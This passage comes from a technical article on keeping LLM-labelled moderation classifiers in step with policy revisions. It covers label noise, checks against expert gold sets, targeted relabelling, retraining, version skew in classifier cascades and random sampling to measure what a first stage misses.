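How much harm these mistakes do depends on whether the classifier can find a pattern in them. Take a group of posts that look alike to the classifier. The score that minimises binary cross-entropy for them is the share that the labeler marked as violations. If all of them are violations and the labeler misses a fraction *ε* at random, a well-trained classifier gives each one a score of about

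s = 1 − ε.

With *ε* at 10%, the score is 0.9, so at a decision threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags all of these posts, including those the labeler missed. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives a similar condition for tasks with several labels. The labeler has to give the true label more often than any single wrong one, by a certain margin.

A consistent misreading affects the classifier differently from random errors. Suppose the platform's exemption covers posts that quote a slur in order to condemn it, and the labeler leaves 1,000 of the 10,000 exempt posts marked as violations. If those 1,000 are scattered at random, the classifier learns a score of about 0.1 for exempt posts and permits them all. If instead the labeler applies the exemption only when the slur is in quotation marks, and the 1,000 posts are the ones without them, the classifier can learn that distinction,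 give those posts a score near 1, and keep flagging others like them. The labeler is right on 90% of the exempt posts in both cases, so measuring its accuracy on them would not distinguish the two.

Random mistakes can also do harm. A platform that lets its classifier remove posts without review may set the threshold at 0.95 to avoid wrongful removals. If the labeler randomly misses 10% of a newly banned kind of post, the classifier learns to score those posts at 0.9, which is below the threshold, so it lets all of them through. The platform could correct this by lowering the threshold for that rule, if it has enough expert labels to notice the problem.

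Real labelers probably make both kinds of mistake. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared Llama-3-70b's labeling errors with artificially generated errors and found that the model's errors reflected relationships between the categories. A labeler that confuses related categories is likely to mislabel text near the boundary a revision has just moved.

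If the large model misreads the policy, collecting more labels from it doesn't help. Palla and colleagues point out that a conventional training set contains so many human labels that individual mistakes partly cancel out. The training set for a distilled classifier may be just as large, but all its labels come from one model reading one text, so the same misreading can affect many of them.

### Comparing the two texts before labelling in bulk

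It is best to catch a misreading before the labeler has applied it to half a million items. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues wait until specialists have relabelled the gold set under the new guidelines, then test both human and automated labelers against only the new expert labels.

Tian and colleagues consider this sufficient to catch a labeler that has become worse on rules that didn't change, because its overall score would fall. A platform can learn more by also running the labeler on the gold set twice, once with the old text and once with the new. Suppose a gold set has 1,000 items, the experts changed 100 of their labels, and the labeler had matched the experts on every item under the old text. The comparison might look like this:

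| | Labeler changed its label | Labeler kept its label |
|---|---|---|
| Experts changed their label | 85 | 15 |
| Experts kept their label | 35 | 865 |

The labeler's accuracy under the new policy is 95%, which many teams would accept. The table shows that it missed 15% of the flip set and that 35 of its 50 mistakes were changes to labels outside that set, which the revision should not have affected. Running the old text a second time would show how many of those 35 changes come from ordinary variation between runs. In a real case, some of the labeler's old labels would have been wrong too, so the team would also need to check each change against the new expert label.

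Experts need to read the 50 items, which they can do in an afternoon, because the counts don't show why the labeler made each mistake. If most of the 15 missed items involve slurs without quotation marks, the new clause probably needs a clearer definition or an example. If the 35 stray changes all concern one old rule, someone may have moved an exception away from it while editing. The experts may also decide that the labeler was right about some items.

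A second labeler can help find suspect items, since Weng and colleagues found that different models changed their verdicts on largely different cases when the policy was merely reworded. It helps less when both models misread a clause in the same way. Tian and colleagues treat high agreement between labelers combined with low accuracy as a sign of such a shared misreading.

Pinterest's published figures suggest how strict the final check should be. They compare each labeler with a single non-expert reviewer on adult content. With a prompt that balanced misses against false alarms, GPT-5 caught a share of violations 13.5 percentage points higher than the reviewer did, but the share of permitted items it wrongly flagged was also 16.5 points higher. With a prompt meant to minimise false alarms, it wrongly flagged a share 0.5 points lower than the reviewer's but caught 10.3 points less of the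 violations. Changing only the prompt therefore moved recall by almost 24 points.

Tian and colleagues suggest, as an example of a release standard, that a prompt should beat the single non-expert reviewer by 5% on informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. All eight combinations of model and prompt in their comparison did worse than that reviewer, so none would pass. The majority vote of three reviewers did 6.8 points better than the single reviewer and would pass. Pinterest says its production systems combine several labelers, so these figures may understate what it achieves in practice. Tian and colleagues give no scores from before and after a policy revision, so the case documents the procedure more than its results.

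Editing the prompt and rerunning the test takes little time, though *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that writing and testing new prompts limits how quickly a platform can adapt. If a team repeats the cycle too often on the same items, the wording may come to suit the gold set better than live traffic. The team can guard against this by setting aside part of the gold set until the wording is final.

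The set also needs enough items that fall under the new clause. An old gold set may contain very few, since the experts chose its items before the clause existed. If the labeler makes no mistakes on 30 such items, its true error rate on them could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With 300 items and no mistakes, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

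## How much old data must be relabelled before retraining

Once the labeler passes its check on the gold set, the hypothetical platform can start correcting the classifier's training data. It stores 500,000 items with labels from version 1 of its policy, and a revision usually makes only a small share of those labels outdated. The platform can relabel everything, relabel only the items whose correct labels have probably changed, keep the old labels and add new ones, or discard the old data and start again.

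### Four ways to repair the training set

Suppose a new ban makes 5,000 of the stored labels stale, or 1% of the set. A targeted search picks out 45,000 items for the labeler to reread, including 4,500 of those with stale labels. In the comparison below, the labeler makes no mistakes, and each of the two choices that rely on new posts also gets 45,000 labels.

| Choice | Labels to produce | Stale labels left | Size of training set |
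|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Relabel only likely flips | 45,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Keep old labels and add new posts | 45,000 | 5,000 | 545,000 |
| Discard old data and label new posts | 45,000 | 0 | 45,000 |

Adding new posts to the old ones requires no search, but it leaves the classifier with contradictory examples. If the new posts have the same mix as the old set, 450 of them fall under the ban. The classifier then sees 450 such posts marked as violations and 5,000 similar ones marked as permitted. Its score for them settles near the share marked as violations, which is

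450 / (450 + 5,000) ≈ 0.08.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still permits the newly banned content. The platform would need more than 5,000 new examples of that content to outnumber the old ones with outdated labels.

Discarding the old data removes the contradiction, but it also removes 495,000 labels that are still correct. That may be reasonable if the revision changes most of the policy, or if the stored posts are too old to resemble what users write now.

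For a small dataset, relabelling everything is the obvious choice. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025) describes a collection of medical abstracts in which annotators marked the outcomes of clinical trials. After annotating 500 abstracts, the team made three changes to the guideline, including one about phrases such as "grade 3 or worse". They then revised those 500 and annotated 140 more under the new version.

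A labeler makes this practical for much larger sets. It would need about 41 hours to label 500,000 items at the 3.4 prompts a second that Cruz Filho and colleagues recorded. That would cost $138 to $636 at the prices in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, or more if every prompt included a long policy. People are far slower. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) found that annotators classified about 100 sentences an hour as subjective or objective. At that pace, one person would need 5,000 hours to label the platform's training set.

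So for short texts, the cost of running the labeler seldom rules out relabelling everything. The labeler's mistakes are a better reason to relabel less. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that it corrects 90% of stale labels and wrongly changes 1% of the others. Relabelling everything then leaves 500 stale labels and adds 4,950 errors, for a total of 5,450, which is more than the 5,000 wrong labels the platform started with. Relabelling only the 45,000 candidates leaves 950 stale labels and adds 405 errors, for a total of 1,355.

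These totals exaggerate the harm of full relabelling, because errors scattered across all kinds of posts affect a classifier less than stale labels concentrated in one kind. Still, the platform gains little by relabelling posts that the revision can't affect.

### Exemptions and bans affect different halves of the data

Many posts can be ruled out by the direction of the revision. Let V₁ be the set of violations under version 1 and V₂ the set under version 2. A pure exemption only removes violations, so V₂ lies inside V₁ and the flip set is

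F = V₁ \ V₂,

the old violations that are no longer violations. Every stale label is therefore among the 50,000 items marked as violations. A pure ban only adds violations, so the flip set is V₂ \ V₁, and every stale label is among the 450,000 items marked as permitted.

After an exemption, the platform needs to reread only the 50,000 old violations, which are 10% of its data. If the exemption makes 10,000 labels stale, rereading the old violations at the same error rates corrects 9,000 of them and adds 400 errors. Rereading the whole set would correct the same 9,000 labels but add 4,900 errors.

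The shortcut of rereading only the examples labelled as violations after an exemption gives a correct training set only if the old labels were correct. Suppose the labeler mistakenly marked 3,000 violations as permitted under version 1. The platform won't reread them, so the classifier will keep learning from the wrong labels.

The labeling model also has to stay the same, since two models can label the same items very differently under one policy. If the platform changes models during a revision, the relabelled items will have the new model's labels and the rest will keep the old model's. The classifier may then learn differences between the two models that are unrelated to the policy.

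A policy revision that exempts some topics and bans others requires a separate search of the old data for each change. When LinkedIn's example policy stops banning cryptocurrency and starts banning prescription drugs, the platform has to look for cryptocurrency among the old violations and for prescription drugs among the permitted posts.

A policy change that only adds prohibitions can't make a violation permitted, so the platform can also use it to check the labeler. If the labeler rereads 2,000 posts previously marked as violations and marks 20 as permitted, either the old labels were wrong or the labeler changes about 1% of labels by mistake. Experts can find out which by reading the 20 posts.

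### Searching for newly banned posts

A ban leaves 450,000 items to consider, and the simplest way to narrow them down is a keyword search. For a ban on selling prescription drugs, searching for drug names will find many posts quickly, but it will miss slang, misspellings and text inside images.

Similarity search can find posts that share no words with the list. An embedding model turns each post into a vector of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The team collects or writes examples of the newly banned content and retrieves the stored posts closest to them. The CaseLaw system from Lu and colleagues depends just as much on finding affected items, because it adapts to a revision only through edits to its library of labelled cases.

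The old classifier's scores can also help identify which posts to relabel. Posts that scored just below the threshold resembled violations under version 1, so a ban that extends an existing rule probably covers many of them. Scores help less when the ban concerns a new subject. In LinkedIn's simulated revision, for example, the old classifiers mostly missed the new spam themes.

In the worked example, the combined search returns 45,000 of the 450,000 permitted items, which leaves a tenth as many to reread. One in ten of these candidates actually changes label under the new policy, and the search finds 90% of all such changes.

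The remaining 500 stale labels are only 0.1% of the data but 10% of the part that the revision changed. They do little harm at a threshold of 0.5 if they are scattered at random, but a search tends to miss the posts that look least like its examples. If most of the 500 are drug ads written in slang, almost all such ads in the training data will be labelled as permitted, and the classifier will let them through.

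To estimate how many flips the search missed, the platform can sample the 405,000 permitted posts that the search did not return. A random sample of 10,000 should contain about 12 flips. Experts need to check the labeler's answers, because it would also wrongly mark about 100 of the sampled posts as violations. If they find 12 flips, the 95% range for the total among the 405,000 posts is roughly 250 to 850. That range is wide, but the platform could still tell if the search had missed half of the flip set, and the 12 posts may show what kind of example the search lacked.

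Experts can also check the labels that the search changed. For the CoPE labeler, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model generate a second version of a policy, labelled the same items under both versions, and reviewed only the mismatches by hand. They did this to find unclear wording, but comparing an old policy with a new one in the same way would produce a list of likely flips. At the error rates above, the 45,000 candidates would produce 4,455 mismatches, which would take about 45 hours to read. Reviewing them would remove the 405 stray changes but would not find the 450 flips that the labeler missed.

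### Storing the clause behind each label

The search can be much smaller if the platform has stored the reason for each label. Ruggeri and colleagues propose this for human annotation. Their annotators don't choose a class. They only pick the guidelines that apply to an item, a step written as

h : X → P(G),

where X is the set of items and P(G) contains every possible selection of guidelines. A separate mapping, r : G → C, then assigns a class to each guideline.

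In moderation, the guidelines would be the clauses of the policy. When the platform drops the cryptocurrency theme from its policy, it changes one entry in r. Every post stored under cryptocurrency alone becomes permitted without anyone rereading it. A post stored under both cryptocurrency and recreational drugs is still a violation.

Adding an exemption to a clause takes more work. Suppose 6,000 of the 50,000 stored violations fall under a clause on slurs, and the revision exempts posts that quote a slur in order to condemn it. The labeler has to reread only those 6,000 posts.

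Stored clauses help less with a new ban, because version 1 usually has no clause for the newly banned content. They help when the ban comes from deleting an old exemption, provided the labeler also recorded why it permitted a post. Ruggeri and colleagues similarly used guidelines for both labels, five for subjective sentences and seven for objective ones.

Ruggeri and colleagues expect their method to limit the cost of annotating again after guidelines change, but they did not measure the saving. When two pairs of annotators worked through 200 sentences, the pair that recorded guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for the other pair. Recording the guidelines adds much less work when a model does the labeling, and gpt-oss-safeguard can already return the number of the broken rule.

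A bigger concern is that annotators agree less on the clause than on the class. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, the two annotators who recorded guidelines scored 46 and 58 on the class in two batches, but 29 and 39 on the guidelines. In 66 of their 115 disagreements over guidelines, they still agreed on the class. A search for posts stored under one clause will therefore miss some that were stored under a neighbouring one.

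Language models had even more trouble naming the guideline that applied to a comment. On a dataset about online sexism, three small models from 2024 had F1 scores of only 5 to 11 out of 100. Newer labelers are probably much better, but in the Bluesky test two recent models never cited about half of the rules. Ruggeri and colleagues also warn against asking for class and guideline together, because an annotator may settle on the class first and then look for a guideline to match. A labeler that returns both in one answer could do the same. It seems safest to search by the stored clause first and then sample posts stored under related clauses.

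### LinkedIn's question-based classifier

Mullick and colleagues built the same separation into the classifier itself. They turn each theme of a policy into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text mentions prescription drugs or supplements. The classifier reads the question together with the post and returns the probability that the answer is yes. Fixed logic outside the model combines the answers into a verdict.

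The spam policy has 17 themes, and checking every post against each one would take a lot of computation. The system therefore first checks whether a post promotes or sells illegal or regulated goods, and runs the 17 theme checks only if the result is yes. If that happened for 25,000 of the invented platform's 1,000,000 daily posts, the classifier would run 425,000 extra times, bringing the average to about 1.4 runs per post.

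The answer is "no" for almost every pairing of a post and a question. With 17 themes and 99 permitted posts for every violation, there would be about 1,700 "no" answers for each "yes". Mullick and colleagues train on only a sample of the "no" answers and deliberately include hard ones, such as permitted posts that a weaker classifier confidently assigns to a theme.

When the policy drops a theme, the platform removes that theme's question, and the stored answers to the other questions remain valid. When the policy adds a theme, only the new question needs labels. The classifier can attempt a new question without any training examples because it has learned to relate the wording of questions to posts.

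In the simulated revision, which added themes, the question-based classifiers had an average recall of 33.7% at 95% precision, compared with 11.4% for ordinary binary classifiers. The question-based classifiers reached 48.2% when their training data covered every theme. The two results come from different test posts, but the gap suggests that labels for a new theme still help. Results varied widely by theme. One model caught 52% of the posts about animal products but only 21% of those about human body parts, and two-thirds of its flags for body parts were wrong.

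### How many labels are enough

Google's advertising team reports in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) that a few hundred well-chosen labels can replace 100,000 ordinary ones. The method is a form of active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label next.

In their process, a language model first labels a large pool of ads from a written description, for example of clickbait. The team clusters the ads labelled clickbait separately from those labelled harmless, then looks for places where clusters of the two kinds overlap. From these overlaps, it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritizes those that represent more of the pool. The team then splits the experts' labels at random, using one part to evaluate the model and the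 other to fine-tune it, and repeats the cycle until agreement with the experts stops improving.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 90% of ads and chance alone would produce 80%, kappa is 0.5. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on an easier and a harder task:

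| Model and task | Kappa with about 100,000 crowdsourced labels | Kappa with 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Part of the gain must come from better labels rather than better selection. The experts agreed with one another at 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, while the crowdsourced labels agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41. Krause and Chang did not test expert labels on randomly selected examples, which would have separated the two effects. The reduction in these experiments was between 220-fold and 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure is for larger production models, for which they publish no scores.

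The smaller model's results are discouraging for distilled classifiers, which are often smaller still. The model did badly with a few hundred labels and no better with 100,000. A platform might do better to use a few hundred expert labels to fine-tune the labeler, then have it relabel the classifier's training data in bulk.

Researchers working with images had earlier studied whether a fixed labelling budget is better used on old items or new ones. In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when broad classes split into finer ones, as when a dataset that recorded only "dog" begins to record breeds. On a collection of plant and animal photographs whose 123 classes became 810, they used 50,000 labels either to relabel the old images or to label new ones.

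Models trained on the new images reached 73.6% accuracy, against 71.3% for models trained on the relabelled old ones. Using new images also leaves the old ones available with their broad labels, and training on both sets raised accuracy to 83.0%. Using the known relation between broad and fine classes raised it further to 84.3%, close to the 84.5% of a model that had fine labels for every image.

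Lin and colleagues conclude that one should always label new data. Their old labels stay true when the classes change, since a picture of a poodle is still a picture of a dog. The conclusion doesn't carry over to most policy revisions, because a post labelled as permitted is mislabelled once the policy bans it. It does fit a platform that splits one category of violation into several. On a dataset of street scenes whose curators had merged some classes and split others, the method based on the relation between classes did no better than simple joint training.

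Part of the approach might still work for an exemption. An old "permitted" label remains correct, and an old "violation" label now means "either still banned or newly exempt". A classifier with separate outputs for the two could learn from an old violation through the sum

p(old violation) = p(still banned) + p(newly exempt),

and would need relabelled examples only to tell them apart. Lin and colleagues' experiments covered images alone, so the benefit for moderation is unknown. Later work also concentrated on refinement. *CLEO* (2024) studied models that must learn new classes while existing ones become more specialised, and its method did better than earlier ones in seven settings on three datasets.

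Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, studied a different budget problem. A company stores a model's predictions for a huge collection of images, a better model appears, and the company can afford to rerun only some of them. Their method estimates a probability p_k for each possible label k of an image and computes the entropy,

S = −Σ p_k log p_k,

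which is high when the label is uncertain. For two labels, it is 0.69 at even odds and 0.06 at 99 to 1. The method reruns the images with the highest entropy.

One study tested this kind of relabelling with 17 image models that arrived one after another. The first model labelled 56.5% of the images correctly. Rerunning every image through each new model and adopting its prediction raised the final accuracy to 79.2%. When only 10% of the images could be rerun per update, choosing them at random reached 71.3%, and choosing them by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, reached 76.1%. The study's method also includes ways to avoid replacing correct predictions with wrong ones.

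Ranking items by uncertainty works here because the true labels never change and the errors are mostly among doubtful cases. But a policy revision can reverse even the most certain labels. An obvious advertisement for cryptocurrency is a clear violation before the exemption and clearly permitted after it, so its entropy is low under both policies. A platform with a limited budget should instead rank items by the probability that the revision changed their label, using the searches described above.

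### Training on the corrected data

The platform can continue training the existing classifier or start afresh. Lin and colleagues compared the two most directly, again with images. On the photographs of plants and animals, models that continued from the old weights reached 73.6%, compared with 65.7% for models that started from random weights. On a simpler set of images, the difference was within the normal variation between runs. The advantage of continuing grew with repeated changes to the classes. After three successive refinements, models that continued reached 63.2%, compared with 48.4% for those that started afresh. Keeping most of the old network fixed and training only a new final layer did much worse than either method, at 50.8% on the photographs.

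These figures probably overstate the benefit for a text classifier. Teams rarely train one from random weights; they normally start from a general language model that already represents the meaning of words. The old classifier's weights also contain the old rule, which helps when the new classes refine that rule but may hurt when the revision reverses it. No moderation study discussed here compares starting from the old weights with starting from a general model. Small classifiers take little compute to train, so a platform can compare both on its gold set.

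Corrected items may also deserve extra weight. With 4,500 corrected labels and 500 stale ones scattered among them, the classifier learns a score of 0.9 for newly banned posts, too low for a platform that removes posts only above 0.95. If each corrected item counts three times, the score becomes

(3 × 4,500) / (3 × 4,500 + 500) ≈ 0.96.

The platform gives this weight to every item that the labeler has reread under version 2, including those it confirmed as permitted. If only the new violations were weighted, the classifier would flag too many permitted posts. For example, in a group of similar borderline posts of which 30% are violations, counting the violations three times would raise the group's score from 0.30 to 0.56, and the classifier would start flagging the whole group at a threshold of 0.5.

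There is little evidence on how much weight to give old and new data. Lin and colleagues put equal numbers of old and new images in each training batch and weighted their losses equally, but did not report testing other proportions. The platform could choose the weight by experiment if it had a gold set with enough newly banned posts.

Retraining can also change verdicts on posts outside the flip set. The risk is greatest when a team continues training only on the items whose labels changed, because that data includes no examples of verdicts that should stay the same. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. A platform that retrains on its full corrected dataset already does this, because about 495,000 of the 500,000 items keep their labels.

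Another remedy is to add a penalty to the loss that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new classifiers' scores on unaffected posts. This preserves the old classifier's correct classifications of those posts, but also its mistakes.

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, limit unwanted change by choosing the training examples. Their method needs a small target set that represents the desired behaviour and a reference set on which the model should stay the same. For a small change Δθ in the model's weights, they approximate the change in its output on the reference set as

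½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive that output is to each direction of change. They calculate the update that most improves performance on the target set within a fixed limit on this quantity. Then they pick the examples whose combined effect on the weights comes closest to that update.

The experiments covered programming, medical questions, emotional-support conversations and instruction following, but not moderation. They used generative models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. In the programming test, the method improved the model's code almost as much as the best alternative did, and it changed the model's score for stereotyped answers by 0.15, compared with 0.54 to 1.16 for the other methods. Those scores varied so much between the three runs that this advantage is uncertain. The method also produced a larger gain in programming and less unwanted change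 than replay with 10% or 20% of old examples.

In the medical test, limiting change also limited the gain in accuracy. Of the candidate examples, 77% improved the target task partly through changes that also affected the reference behaviour. The method lost less truthfulness than the alternatives, but it raised accuracy on medical questions by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the best alternative. A narrow exemption could create the same conflict in a classifier, because examples that teach it to permit quoted slurs may also make it more lenient towards slurs in general.

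For a policy revision, the target set would contain posts whose labels experts changed under the new policy, and the reference set would contain posts whose labels stayed the same. Jung and colleagues caution that an incomplete reference set can make the unwanted change look smaller than it is. For example, if the platform's reference set contained no posts that use slurs as insults, the method could not detect that the classifier had begun to permit them.

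## When the stages apply different versions of the policy

The labeler can work from a new policy text on the day the platform adopts it, but correcting the training data and retraining the classifier take time. Until the classifier is retrained, parts of the moderation system apply different versions of the policy at the same time, which is called version skew. Stored decisions can also reflect the old policy, and human reviewers can still be applying it.

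A small classifier and the large model that labels its training data disagree on some posts even when both work from the same policy, because the classifier has learned only an approximation of the labels. To separate this ordinary disagreement from skew, a team can collect posts on which the classifier and the updated labeler differ, then rerun the labeler on them with the old text. Suppose there are 1,000 such posts, and with the old text the labeler agrees with the classifier on 700 of them. The change of text caused those 700 disagreements, and retraining on corrected labels should remove most of them. The other 300 will probably persist. Rewording a policy can also change labels outside the flip set, so some of the 700 may be the labeler's mistakes, and experts should read a sample before the team blames the classifier.

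### Four combinations of revision and design

The harm from an outdated classifier depends on whether the revision tightened or loosened the policy and on whether the classifier can act alone. The table covers the case where the labeler applies the new text correctly.

| Revision | First stage can remove posts alone | First stage only selects posts for the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing, such as an exemption | It removes newly exempt posts that it confidently scores as violations | It escalates newly exempt posts, and the labeler clears them at the cost of extra calls |
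| Widening, such as a new ban | It leaves up newly banned posts that it confidently scores as harmless | It fails to escalate many newly banned posts, so they stay up |

Suppose the invented platform exempts 2,000 posts a day, and the labeler clears 90% of the exempt posts it receives. If the old first stage can remove posts alone, it might remove 80% of the exempt posts and escalate another 15%. The share wrongly removed is then

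0.80 + 0.15 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.815,

or 1,630 posts a day. If the first stage only selects posts and escalates 95% of the exempt ones, the share is 0.95 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.095, or 190 posts. The platform also pays for 1,900 calls to the labeler, many of which a retrained first stage could avoid.

When the first stage selects content for later stages, a platform that narrows its policy is therefore better off updating the labeler immediately than waiting until the classifier is ready, because some skew is better than having every stage apply the old rule.

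Neither design helps much after a new ban, because the labeler can't flag a post it never receives. Missed posts are also harder to notice than mistaken removals, because people can appeal a removal but have no reason to complain when their banned post stays up.

### A new ban behind an old first stage

Suppose the platform bans a kind of post that users publish 2,000 times a day. It updates the labeler, a large model, to the new policy but keeps the old first stage, which escalates only 15% of the newly banned posts, or 300. The labeler catches 90% of those, or 270, so the cascade catches 13.5% of the newly banned posts. If the platform retrains the first stage so that it escalates 95% of these posts, the labeler receives 1,900 and catches 1,710, or 85.5% of the total.

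In general, if F₊ is the set of newly banned posts, the cascade's recall on it is

R = P(escalated | F₊) × P(flagged | escalated, F₊) = r₁ × r₂.

The result cannot exceed *r₁*, the share that the first stage escalates. A perfect labeler would raise the total from 270 posts to 300, while retraining the first stage adds 1,440. A team trying to fix poor enforcement would therefore gain far more by retraining the first stage than by refining the labeler's prompt.

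The factor *r₂* applies only to posts that reach the labeler, and it may change when the first stage does. Among newly banned posts, an old first stage mostly escalates those that look like older violations. A retrained one also escalates less typical posts, which may be harder to label correctly, so 85.5% could be too high.

Whether 15% is realistic depends on the ban. It is close to the 11.4% recall in LinkedIn's simulated revision, but that figure comes from a strict threshold. A first stage that only selects posts for the labeler has a looser threshold, so it should let more through. If the ban extends an existing rule, *r₁* could be far above 15%.

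Where the first stage can also remove posts alone, the formula gains a term for *a*, the share of newly banned posts that it flags without help:

R = a + r₁ × r₂.

An old classifier has no reason to flag most of these posts confidently, so *a* will usually be small.

Recall over the whole policy makes the failure look smaller than it is. If the cascade still catches 85.5% of the 10,000 violations a day that the old policy already covered, it catches 8,550 of them, plus 270 of the 2,000 newly banned posts. Overall recall is then 8,820 out of 12,000, or 73.5%, which looks like a moderate decline even though the cascade misses most of the newly banned posts.

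### Why the system's own logs can hide the problem

The platform may not see the 73.5% figure, because calculating it requires knowing how many violations the first stage missed, and the logs contain the labeler's verdicts only on escalated posts. If experts check those verdicts, they find that the labeler caught 270 of the 300 newly banned posts it received, a recall of 90%. Daily removals also rise by 270, as one would expect if the ban had taken effect.

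A system that works well could produce the same log. If users published only 316 newly banned posts a day and the first stage escalated 95% of them, the labeler would again receive 300 and catch 270. Its verdicts alone are therefore not enough to determine whether these posts are rare and mostly escalated or common and mostly missed by the first stage.

Training on these logs would prolong the problem. The labeler applies the new policy only to posts that the old classifier escalates, so a training set built from the labeler's daily output would contain the 300 newly banned posts that were escalated and none of the other 1,700. The retrained classifier might get better at catching posts like those 300 and still miss the rest.

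### A random sample that bypasses the first stage

To find out what the first stage misses, the platform can draw random posts from those it did not escalate and send them to the labeler anyway. If the first stage passes on 25,000 of the day's 1,000,000 posts, 975,000 remain, including 1,700 newly banned ones. At 90% recall, the labeler would recognise 1,530 of them, so the rate at which it finds them in a random sample is

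p = 1,530 / 975,000 ≈ 0.16%.

A sample of about 1,900 posts has a 95% chance of containing at least one that the labeler recognises. Finding one proves little, though, because any first stage misses some. A sample of 10,000 is far more informative. If the first stage escalates only 15% of newly banned posts, the labeler should find about 16 of them in the sample. The same log would also fit 316 such posts a day with 95% of them escalated, and in that case the expected number is 0.15.

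Measuring the size of the gap takes more. For rare posts, the number found varies by roughly its square root, so estimating *p* to within a relative margin *δ* at 95% confidence requires a sample of about

n ≈ (1.96 / δ)² / p.

For a 20% margin of error, the platform needs to sample about 61,000 posts to find about 96 newly banned ones. A 10% margin would take a sample four times as large.

The labeler's 10,000 calls would cost only roughly $3 to $13 at the prices given earlier, and most of the work is expert review. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, the labeler raises about 100 false alarms in a sample of 10,000. It also finds about 5 violations of the old rules that the first stage missed. The experts therefore read about 120 flagged posts to confirm 16 newly banned ones. Running the flagged posts through the labeler again with the old policy text helps separate old violations from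 newly banned posts, because the labeler should flag only the former.

This sample measures only the first-stage misses that the labeler recognises. If the labeler misreads part of the ban, it will miss the same kinds of posts in the sample as in ordinary traffic, and only the gold set can reveal the error.

The platform could collect such a sample continuously. At 1,000 posts a day, this would add 4% to the labeler's workload, and the team would have its 10,000 posts ten days after the ban. Sampling more posts in the first days would give the team an answer sooner.

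### First stages that detect a topic

Skew matters less when the first stage was never trained to recognise violations, as in OpenAI's biology safeguards. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and use other tools, gives figures for both stages. The first stage decides only whether content relates to biology. A reasoning model then places the assistant's response in a taxonomy that separates help with weapons, high-risk research with both good and harmful uses, and general scientific explanation.

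If OpenAI moved a laboratory technique from the low-risk category to the high-risk one, requests about it would still concern biology, so the first stage would escalate them as before. The reasoning model would apply the revised policy at once. In the formula, *r₁* would stay the same because the revision doesn't affect what the first stage was trained to detect.

OpenAI set the threshold of its biology classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, and measured a recall of 96.0%. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of violations on a difficult test. Multiplying the two figures gives about 80%, but this is only an illustration, because they come from different test sets and OpenAI chose the difficult examples partly because an earlier version of the monitor had missed them. A recall of 96% on biology in general doesn't guarantee 96% on the flip set. If a revision concerns an obscure technique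 that people describe in unusual words, many of the missed 4% could be posts about it.

The design costs more because the first stage also escalates harmless content on the topic. In addition, the biology classifier's precision was 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it escalated was not about biology.

A topic-based first stage fails when the policy is extended to a new topic. A biology classifier would escalate a request for malware only by accident, whatever policy the second stage applied. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) describes a separate first stage for cybersecurity, again followed by a reasoning model with its own taxonomy. Each new topic needs its own classifier, or at least a new output, and therefore new training data.

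Whether a revision stays within a topic isn't always obvious. The first check in LinkedIn's question-based system is for illegal or regulated goods. Advertisements for prescription drugs would clearly pass it, so a ban on them could take effect without changing that check. But LinkedIn's example update also banned supplements, which shops in many countries sell freely, and the first check might well stop those posts from reaching the new question. Before relying on a topic-based first stage, a team can run it on the posts whose labels the experts changed and count how many it escalates.

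### Stored decisions as another stage

Many systems store their verdicts to avoid reviewing the same content twice. A cache returns the stored verdict when an identical post appears, and a similarity system copies a verdict to nearly identical posts. Either one can keep applying the old policy after the platform has updated every model.

Stored verdicts add another factor to the recall on newly banned posts. If *s* is the share of escalated posts that receive an old "permitted" verdict from the store, the formula becomes

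R = r₁ × (1 − s) × r₂.

With the retrained first stage and *s* at 30%, recall is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 60%. The platform catches 1,197 of the 2,000 newly banned posts instead of 1,710. Advertisers and spammers often repeat the same material, so *s* could be even higher for their posts.

The Google Ads system that Qiao and colleagues published in 2024 contains several such stores. Over 30 days it collected 400 million images and reduced them to 400,000 for review by a large model. One step discards images that the model reviewed on earlier days, and another discards images that already have a label. The system also keeps selected reviewed images as "known images" and copies their labels to new images that are near-duplicates. This copying doubled the number of ads labelled as violations.

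The labels then help determine what the model reviews next. The system looks for candidates that resemble known violations, the model reviews some of them, and the system adds the newly labeled images to the known images for the next round. This feedback loop extends the model's coverage as long as the policy stays the same.

Qiao and colleagues describe the work on the model's prompt as something done once for each policy, and they don't discuss revisions. In the published design, a revision would cause problems unless Google also deleted the affected labels. If the revision allowed a kind of image that was previously banned, near-duplicates of stored violations would still be labeled as violations, and the search for similar candidates would still send the model images that are now allowed. If the revision banned a new kind of image, the system would skip images of that kind that the model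 had already approved. It would also have few known examples of the new violation to use in searching for others, although it can find candidates in other ways, such as by looking at accounts with past violations.

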